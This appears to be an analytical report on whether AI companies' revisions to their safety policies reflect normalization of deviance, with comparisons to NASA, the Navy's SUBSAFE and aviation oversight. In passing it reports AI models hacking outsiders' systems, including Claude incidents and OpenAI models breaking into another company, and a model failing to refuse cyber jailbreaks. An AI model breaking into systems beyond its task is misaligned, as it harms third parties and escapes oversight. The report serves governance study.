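The Midas Project comes closer to tracking change. Its Safety Watchtower monitors AI companies' policy pages for edits, including unannounced ones. In March 2025, the group noticed that Anthropic had removed a set of voluntary commitments to the Biden White House from its website. The discovery was useful, but a removed page needs a follow-up, because two months later version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still cited those commitments as ones the policy helped to satisfy. The group's Seoul Tracker uses a fixed but broad baseline,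 grading companies on promises they made at a 2024 summit in South Korea.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how well companies manage risk. It lowered Anthropic's score after version 2.0, mainly because the thresholds and safeguards had become less specific. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asks a panel of experts to give companies letter grades in several areas, including their safety frameworks.

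Scores like these are easy to understand, and they can cover practice as well as wording. But a company can loosen one rule, tighten another and keep the same grade. A score can also change because the raters have revised their method or now expect more, so two editions are comparable only if both use the same criteria. Raters could solve much of the problem by publishing the score for each criterion and rescoring old versions whenever the criteria change.

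Companies' own logs explain individual changes, sometimes well, but the company chooses which changes to mention. For example, Anthropic's promise to keep its finances ready for a pause disappeared without an entry in the policy's log. Anthropic's archive of Roadmap goals is a better model because it preserves each goal's old wording, along with its target date and the reason for the change.

### What the law requires developers to publish

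Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new text and a justification. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework.

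New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law, including the duty to publish and justify material modifications within 30 days. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress could still override both laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that a leaked federal bill drafted by Anthropic would have been better than nothing, given how much state law it would have replaced.

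The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires signatories to give more detail about changes than the American laws do. Every update to a framework must have a version number, a date, and a change log that explains how and why the company changed the framework. The company must give the EU's AI Office access to the complete text within five business days of confirming the update. The public may see much less, because signatories only have to publish a summary, and only if this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

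None of these rules requires a company to compare its framework with the first version or the strictest one. California requires a company to justify a change only if that particular change is material, so a company could make ten small changes, each too minor to need a justification, and end up with a very different policy. Lawmakers could close this gap by defining a material change relative to the last version the company justified in public, and by requiring companies to keep old versions online.

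The duty to justify changes under California's law may also apply to a different document from the one outsiders watch. GovAI notes that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its better-known Preparedness Framework. If a company loosened its voluntary policy but left its compliance document unchanged, it might not have to justify the change.

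## Do the changes at AI developers amount to normalization of deviance?

A record of loosened commitments shows that a company's limits have moved, but not why. Barkett and colleagues think AI developers work under the same conditions that led NASA and Boeing to accept growing danger. Defenders of the changes reply that the companies wrote their first policies largely by guesswork and are now correcting them.

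### The case for normalization

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from earlier research on disasters and look for each in AI development. The leading companies compete with one another, and governments in the United States and China treat AI as a matter of national security, so anyone who wants to delay a release faces strong production pressure. When a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, people take this as evidence that the model and its tests were sound. Each uneventful release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model, even though that model is more capable. Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers, product teams and executives have different information and incentives, and people who find a weakness may lack the authority to stop a release. Independent oversight is weak because the companies write, run and enforce their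 own tests, and outsiders struggle to match their expertise, which comes mostly from building the models.

The evidence for pressure and weak oversight is good. Karnofsky has described the pressure from inside Anthropic, and the companies' frameworks show who judges the tests. The evidence for false assurance is much weaker, although false assurance is the mechanism closest to what happened with the O-rings. Barkett and colleagues point to the Hugging Face incident, which shows that the danger was real, but not that earlier safe releases had made anyone at OpenAI complacent.

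They also cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues as a sign that these mechanisms appear wherever organizations manage risk under competitive pressure. The review can't establish that, because it covers only papers that already use the term "normalization of deviance".

Barkett and colleagues caution that "consistency is not proof", because resignations and policy revisions would also happen at a company that was learning under difficult conditions. They chose their historical cases for the quality of the records, so the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to disaster. They also accept that people in AI safety are much more aware of the risks than NASA was at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness isn't enough if the organization stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

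### A test based on what the changes follow

The paper proposes a partial test. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new safety findings and strengthen or qualify their capability thresholds. If they are normalizing deviance, the revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its competitors should become more entrenched.

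The clauses about competitors have changed as normalization predicts. Anthropic's grew broader with each major rewrite, and OpenAI and Google both added one in 2025. The prediction about thresholds is less useful, because a qualification that clarifies a threshold can also loosen it. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that AI progress must double relative to two separate baselines, which made its automated-research threshold clearer but harder to reach. Researchers could disagree about whether that change was learning or normalization.

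The release date of version 3.0 is poor evidence of what caused the change. Anthropic released it during a dispute with the Pentagon over its usage policy (The Greek Courier, 2026), but Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year.

A more basic problem is that the test has only two outcomes, so it can't separate normalization from open renegotiation or knowing risk-taking. Suppose a company announces that it is loosening a rule because its competitors haven't adopted it. The test would count this as normalization, even though the company's staff know they are departing from the old rule. The test can still help show whether a change had a safety reason or a competitive one.

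### Is there a standard to depart from?

NASA had decades of engineering practice behind it, whereas AI developers have no mature standard for what counts as safe. Barkett and colleagues think this makes drift more likely, because whatever the industry does becomes the standard. It could also mean that the changes at AI developers aren't deviance, because there is no standard to deviate from.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that suitable standards do exist and that AI developers have ignored them. They accuse the developers of "safety revisionism", or keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing its meaning. In older industries, society sets a limit on how much risk to tolerate, and engineers then write a safety case to show that a system meets that limit in a particular use. Google DeepMind's framework instead used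 a safety case to help set the target for its safeguards.

They follow the example of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose each person to at most a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, and that designers should aim for one in 100 million. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risks and the public's representatives should decide which to accept. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk would equal the yearly chance of the catastrophe, so Starr's upper limit would allow at most a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year.

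Engineers also grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. Khlaaf and Myers West list four grades, of which the lowest allows failure 1 to 10 per cent of the time and the highest at most 0.01 per cent. OpenAI's Astra model failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which would put its refusals in the lowest grade. This comparison is rough because the requests were deliberate attacks and OpenAI had other filters behind the refusals. If a second filter independently caught 99 per cent of the requests the model failed to refuse, the combined failure rate would be 0.085 per cent, which is two grades higher.

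So AI developers can be held to standards from elsewhere. But Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military uses, and they don't show that AI companies once met such standards and later relaxed them. They criticize the companies for never adopting them, which may be worse than drift but is a different problem.

An organization can normalize departures from its own written standard, even if its industry has no other standard. The shuttle was a new technology too, and Thiokol worked out the 0.090-inch figure for O-ring erosion only after flights had begun. The lack of a mature standard matters more for judging whether the drift is dangerous than for judging whether it has occurred, because a threshold guessed in 2023 may not have been the right one.

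Precise guesses are still easier to check. SaferAI complained that version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy made outsiders trust the company when they had hoped to check it. One reader of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* added that the test results would go to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release the model, and wished that Anthropic had been more open about weakening the policy. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had called the new approach "more flexible and nuanced". It also said that Anthropic was keeping its general commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which the company dropped sixteen months later.

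### The argument over version 3.0

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, presents it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* mainly as a correction of design flaws. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. They wanted to push companies to build protections, try out practices that governments could later require, and create agreement about the risks. He writes that a voluntary pause was never a main goal, and METR's original proposal already let a company continue in some circumstances if others were racing ahead. But the company was supposed to say explicitly that its development was no longer safe.

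Karnofsky now thinks this proposal wrongly assumed that tests would reveal a clear line between safe and dangerous models. More than nine months after Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused while the evidence was this unclear might not persuade any others to do the same.

He also describes how the old rules affected people at Anthropic. The ASL-3 goal of resisting jailbreaks was hard but achievable, and it got many departments to work together on something they might otherwise have neglected. The next level seemed to require protection against theft by states, which Anthropic's leaders thought they might well need within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it that soon without something like a pause, possibly for years, and the earlier urgency disappeared.

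This is valuable evidence about how a safety rule can fail. It shows that the old limit was harder to measure and more expensive to meet than Anthropic had expected, which gives Anthropic a reason to renegotiate it. But to show that exceeding the limit was safe, Anthropic would need different evidence, namely that the limit was stricter than safety required.

Anthropic's other argument, that pausing alone could make the world less safe, has no close parallel at NASA, where keeping the shuttle on the ground put nobody at risk. Suppose a careful AI company adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and its competitors add four. If the careful company pauses, the total falls from five points to four, so pausing makes the world less safe only if it also raises the competitors' risk by more than one point. That could happen if the company's safety research and example do enough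 to reduce the competitors' risk. But nobody can measure this effect well, and every company has an interest in believing it is the careful one.

GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at first had a rather negative view of version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They worried that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had kept the promise in its policy and used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred an honest change to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also pointed out that if the problem is one of collective action, by its own logic Anthropic must push harder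 for regulation.

They also identify a change in the baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future protections and could lower them if competitors lacked similar ones. It now starts from weaker protections and plans to add the stronger ones if others do so or if it has a clear lead. The baseline can therefore move under open renegotiation, because Anthropic's future protections will depend partly on what its competitors do.

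Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he argued that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them made future trust and coordination harder.

### Calvin and Amodei

The dispute resumed in October 2026, after a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that Anthropic, long associated with safety, was now on the defensive. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published nine criticisms of the company. His targets included version 3.0, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally.

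In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces and summarizes, Amodei described the computing deals as ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He also listed steps Anthropic had taken for safety at a commercial cost, such as delaying its Mythos model, building strict biological filters and supporting California's SB 53. All of this reflected the company's "race to the top" strategy, which rests on the idea that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry, and can do so much more effectively if its models are among the best.

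Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic cares about more than money. It is weaker evidence against normalization, because an organization can make sacrifices for safety while one of its standards slips. NASA, for example, spent heavily on safety while it was accepting damaged O-rings.

The most relevant of Calvin's examples was a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic wrote that a "misconfiguration" explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. Normalization often begins when an organization reclassifies a warning sign as a technical fault, although sometimes the fault really is technical. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. NASA, by contrast, kept using its reclassification of O-ring erosion as a reason to fly.

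### Four decisions

The answers to the diagnostic questions vary by decision. All four decisions below involved a written rule, so the table focuses on the evidence, the effect on later decisions, and whether people saw the change.

| Decision | New safety evidence? | New reference for later decisions? | Did people notice the change? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its ASL-3 security standard (May 2025) | None published, only an argument about likely threats | Yes | Anthropic logged it, but staff disagreed about what the standard meant | Open renegotiation, possibly with some normalization |
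| Anthropic drops its general commitment to pause (February 2026) | Yes, about problems with the rule, but not that exceeding it was safe | Yes, explicitly | Yes | Open renegotiation |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex with disputed safeguards (February 2026) | No, OpenAI couldn't reliably measure the ability in question | Apparently not | OpenAI acknowledged an apparent mismatch | Knowing risk-taking |
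| OpenAI extends its monitoring (August 2026) | Yes, the Hugging Face incident | Yes | Yes | Learning |

Anthropic's security change is the best candidate for normalization. It came shortly before the company first had to meet the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky writes that some people at Anthropic thought the standard required protection against sophisticated employees with authorized access to model weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded sophisticated insiders, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met that lower bar even without one of its main new security measures. He doesn't link this disagreement to the policy change. But if people disagree about where a limit is, some of them can relax it without thinking they have moved it. However, Anthropic published the change with a reason, and it was a single revision rather than a series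 of precedents.

The end of the pause commitment fits open renegotiation much more clearly, because Anthropic announced it, explained it and acknowledged what it was giving up. However, the people who bear the risk had no say in the decision. Some critics see the whole effort to build advanced AI as knowing risk-taking. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writes that leaders of AI companies regularly acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and carry on because they think they can race more safely than their competitors.

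Amodei wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would instead pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. They disagree about which risk is worth taking, but both treat the danger as real, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that Anthropic's leaders have stopped noticing it.

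The verdict on GPT-5.3-Codex is the least certain. The people responsible knew about the apparent mismatch when they released the model. If they sincerely believed the rule didn't apply, they were interpreting it leniently and may not have thought they were taking an extra risk. The lenient reading would count as normalization only if it had become a precedent, and OpenAI's stricter handling of Astra six months later suggests it didn't.

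OpenAI's new monitoring rules are the clearest case of learning. They addressed a gap exposed by a safety failure weeks earlier, and the company gave up computing power to run them. They would also count as learning under Barkett and colleagues' test. However, OpenAI introduced them only after the models had broken into another company's systems.

### The missing internal records

These verdicts rest mostly on documents that the companies wrote for outsiders. Vaughan first concluded that people had broken rules in the Challenger case, and she gave up that view only because she could check it against NASA's own records. Without such records, outsiders who study AI companies could make the same mistake, or they could trust a policy that only looks orderly on paper.

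Companies now publish hundreds of pages about their models, but Amodei admits in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Drafts, objections and internal messages from before each decision would matter most. They could show whether people compared a new rule with the original one, and whether they wrote down the safety argument before or after they knew what they wanted to do.

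Barkett and colleagues suggest using testimony from former employees as a partial substitute. They name Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, who all left OpenAI, and report that several such accounts describe standards eroding as releases passed without visible harm. These accounts are important because the public documents provide the least evidence for this mechanism. But people who resign over safety are more likely than colleagues who stay to have seen problems, or to interpret what they saw as a problem. These three also left in 2024, before any of the four decisions in the table. Karnofsky's account is closer to the decisions at Anthropic, but he was defending a policy he had helped to write.

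## What has kept safety limits from moving?

The US Navy has kept one set of safety requirements in force for more than 60 years, largely by taking decisions about them away from the managers who have to deliver submarines on time. It adopted them after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that Thresher had gone to sea even though shipyard workers had found 14 per cent of the brazed joints they tested substandard. They had tested 145 of roughly 3,000, as many as they could without delaying the ship, and the failure rate implied that more than 400 were bad.

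### The Navy's SUBSAFE programme

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. The programme aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that this narrow scope makes the extra rigour practical.

To certify a submarine, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning a record of an observation, measurement or test that someone else can check. It will not certify a weld without that record, however good the welder. It doesn't accept estimated probabilities instead, so it would have rejected a figure like the 99 per cent that NASA's safety office produced for the foam ramps.

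Three separate offices share control. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, but can choose only among designs that a technical authority has approved. The technical authority controls the requirements and decides whether to waive them. A safety office audits everyone's compliance, and any of the three can stop a certification until its concern is resolved. This interrupts drift by preventing the person who needs an exception from also deciding whether it is acceptable. At NASA, by contrast, Mulloy managed the boosters and also waived the launch constraint on them.

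Audit teams have 20 to 30 members, about four-fifths of them from other sites in the programme, so most haven't spent years getting used to local habits. They compare the work with the written requirements, which gives them a fixed baseline.

SUBSAFE still drifted. In the mid-1980s the Navy reviewed the programme after audits and a number of incidents had raised concerns, and the loss of Challenger added urgency. Sullivan said the reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success" and people who had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy found this normalization before it had lost a certified submarine. Until then it had audited only individual submarines, but after the review it began auditing shipyards, other facilities and its own headquarters every two years.

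The requirements have changed too, 37 times in the first 11 years. But a steering group has to approve changes to the programme's policy, so a manager whose submarine is behind schedule can't change it alone.

### How good is SUBSAFE's record?

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only USS Scorpion, in 1968, which it had not certified under SUBSAFE, according to NAVSEA, the command that oversees the programme. This comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because losses had already slowed to one every six years between the end of the Second World War and the start of the programme, when only three of the submarines on Leveson's list sank. At that rate the Navy would have expected to lose about ten more in 60 years, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about 1 in 2,000.

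Luck is therefore a poor explanation. But submarine designs and the way the Navy used its fleet also changed, so we can't tell from the record how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE or from any one part of it. The independent safety office, for example, was only created in 1985.

The Navy's handling of the submarine Scorpion shows the pressure on such a programme. SUBSAFE's requirements had made parts such as seawater piping scarce, and the Navy wanted shorter overhauls because of the Cold War. In 1967 the Navy gave Scorpion a reduced overhaul and deferred its SUBSAFE inspections. The submarine sank a year later with 99 men aboard. One of its own torpedoes probably exploded, so SUBSAFE certification might not have saved it.

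The best evidence that the engineering works comes from USS San Francisco, which hit an underwater mountain in January 2005. The collision killed one crew member and badly damaged the bow, but the pressure hull held, the emergency system for emptying the ballast tanks worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

Certifying safety from documents also depends on the documents being truthful. Space War's *US Navy boosts monitoring of subs after falsified steel tests* reported that Elaine Thomas, head of metallurgy at a foundry that supplied steel for submarine hulls, gave passing grades to steel that had failed its tests for more than 30 years. Her false results covered nearly half of the foundry's high-yield steel for Navy submarines. The company discovered them only in 2017, according to The Hill's *Supplier delivered bad steel to Navy for subs, say court documents*. An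 auditor who checked only that each batch had a test record would have found nothing wrong.

### NASA after Columbia

The Columbia board admired SUBSAFE because it separated jobs that NASA had combined. The shuttle programme controlled its schedule and budget as well as its technical requirements and the waivers to them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported.

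In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could grant waivers, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly. That second power would have mattered in October 2002, when the shuttle's own managers chose not to record the loss of bipod foam as an anomaly.

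The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation as a model. This non-profit independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones, but the rockets may have differed in other ways, so the checks alone may not explain the gap.

NASA already had plenty of advice before the Columbia accident. In 1999, more than three years earlier, a review team correctly warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify more risk, but the team had no power to stop a launch. Neither did the safety advisory panel that Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire in 1967. All nine of the panel's members resigned in 2003 after the accident investigation board and Congress criticized its lack of influence, FlightGlobal reported.

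NASA created a technical authority and an engineering and safety centre that tests and analyses problems independently of the projects. In 2005 an outside panel found that NASA had completed 12 of 15 recommended improvements, but some members said the agency still suffered from "smugness substituting for knowledge" (Kestenbaum, 2005, *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*). NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times without losing one, but that is too few flights to rule out anything except loss rates above about 13 per cent per flight.

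A better test came in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule had propulsion trouble while carrying two astronauts. NASA studied the flight data, ran tests on the ground and brought the capsule home without them. Columbia's managers, by contrast, had declined to seek pictures of the wing. But investigators of the Starliner flight later found "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" that helped expose the crew to unacceptable risk, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Report Reveals the Failures That Left Two Astronauts Stranded*. NASA seems to have become better at responding to a visible problem than at preventing one.

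An independent authority also needs engineers who know enough to disagree. In its report for 2025, NASA's safety panel listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the panel warned that budget cuts were shrinking NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960, and that buying flights as a commercial service made it less clear who was accountable for safety. In 2003, Sullivan had worried about cuts to the Navy's engineering staff.

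### Waivers, incident reports and investigations

A waiver that expires forces someone to decide again, which should keep an exception from becoming permanent, but only if the person signing has to compare the current condition with the original requirement. Expiring waivers did little to stop drift in the case of the O-rings, where Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row against a baseline that kept shifting.

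Requiring a more senior signature for each successive waiver makes the fifth harder to get than the first. But senior officials usually know less about the hardware, and headquarters approval of the 1983 booster-joint waiver did not stop the drift. The Navy's SUBSAFE program instead treats waivers as exceptions and sends them to specialists who aren't responsible for the schedule. That seems the better design, although the evidence for it is the program's overall record, not a test of the waiver rule.

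Confidential incident reporting works against structural secrecy and the habit of counting near misses as successes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. Their airline had warned its own pilots, but pilots at other airlines had not heard about it. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report such incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that are reported promptly.

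The 1974 crash is a strong reason to share reports of near misses, but it doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying has become safer for many reasons, and voluntary reports can't measure how often something happens. People also may not use a reporting channel. The Columbia board found that shuttle staff seldom filed hazard reports and had difficulty getting dissenting views to senior managers, even though NASA had an anonymous reporting system.

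Barkett and colleagues propose AI versions of both this system and the NTSB, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA and publishes its findings in full. Investigators who had no part in earlier approvals can go back to the original rule, as the NTSB did after the Bedford crash. That case is good evidence that independent investigators can expose drift, but weaker evidence that they can stop it, since NASA had a thorough outside report on Challenger and later lost Columbia.

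### Evaluators and reviewers at AI companies

In autumn 2026 Amodei called on all AI companies to accept embedded evaluators, like the outsiders who now work inside Anthropic. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Embedded evaluators could counter structural secrecy because they needn't rely on what a company chooses to publish. They might also see the drafts and objections that would show how the company reached a decision.

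But evaluators with access may still lack authority. SUBSAFE's safety office can halt a certification, whereas an evaluator who can only advise is closer to NASA's old safety panel. Evaluators' funding matters too. In 1990 congressional auditors found that NASA's safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Barkett and colleagues propose paying evaluators from sources other than the companies and letting them publish their own assessments. The arrangement at Anthropic is too new to have a track record.

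Outside review of risk reports has a short but encouraging record. METR found fault with the automated-research sections of Anthropic's first two reports. In October Mowshowitz described METR as questioning the company's method while agreeing that the risk was low. Such disagreement is useful because a weak argument that nobody challenges can become the precedent for the next decision.

Anthropic's policy requires such reviews only in narrow circumstances. The company says there are too few established organizations for it to do more. GovAI replies that a promise to work with such organizations would help create demand for them.

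A company that picks its own reviewer may pick a lenient one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to approve Anthropic's reviewers guards against this. This arrangement resembles the Navy's separation of powers but is weaker, because the trustees don't control the safety requirements.

### Limits shared by several developers

Outside checks on a company don't remove the pressure from its competitors. In November 2026 Amodei outlined a law for the most advanced AI, based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits and pacing. The speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

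On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and show at each new threshold that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Shared limits would directly reduce production pressure. If every developer has to build the same safeguard, none gains a lead by skipping it, and a company has less reason to loosen its own rules to keep up with a rival that has none. The rules for twin-engine flights are a partial precedent, because the FAA applied the same engine-shutdown limits to every airline under its authority. But the FAA could count shutdowns, whereas OpenAI hasn't specified its first threshold or what evidence would pass the monitoring check.

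OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to tell when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 8 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as hard for the model as guessing among eight equally likely options. Developers' scores are comparable only if they use the same text and divide it into pieces the same way, and a good score doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

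The limits would also change as confidence in safety grows, which is reasonable if the confidence comes from better evidence. But if it comes from a run of releases without a disaster, several companies could drift together, and none would have a stricter competitor to compare itself with.

### What strict limits cost

Thomas told investigators that she may have faked some results because she thought it was "a stupid requirement" to test steel at −100°F, Asia Times reported. People are more likely to work around a rule if they don't accept the reason for it. The Navy's reactor programme records why it adopted every technical requirement, which should help later engineers tell whether a rule is obsolete or just inconvenient. Some rules do become obsolete, such as the 60-minute limit on twin-engine airliners, which outlasted the piston engines it was written for.

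This is a bigger problem for AI developers than for the Navy. Flooding is an old and well-understood danger, while developers have had to write limits for abilities that no model yet had. GovAI reports that Anthropic now considers it "overly rigid" to specify protections far in advance. Leveson thinks most of SUBSAFE's principles could work in private industry, since contractors already follow them, but the Navy has no commercial competitors. Developers could copy the Navy's rules about who may change a limit more easily than they could match its confidence about where the limit belongs.

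If reaching a limit requires expensive safeguards, a company also has a motive not to admit reaching it, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Suppose a company would lose 20 units if it crossed a threshold without declaring it, and 2 units if it declared. Declaring is then worthwhile once the chance of having crossed exceeds 10 per cent (2 ÷ 20). If the required safeguards raise the loss from declaring to 16 units, the chance must exceed 80 per cent. Staff can put off declaring without lying, by sincerely asking for more evidence. Companies don't always behave this way, and OpenAI rated Astra critical despite the expense.

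Weakening the safeguards would reduce the motive, but also the protection. Another option is to start with a restriction mild enough to apply while the evidence is still unclear. After Thresher sank, the Navy limited how deep its submarines could dive rather than keeping the whole fleet in port, and it lifted the limit for each submarine only after independent recertification.
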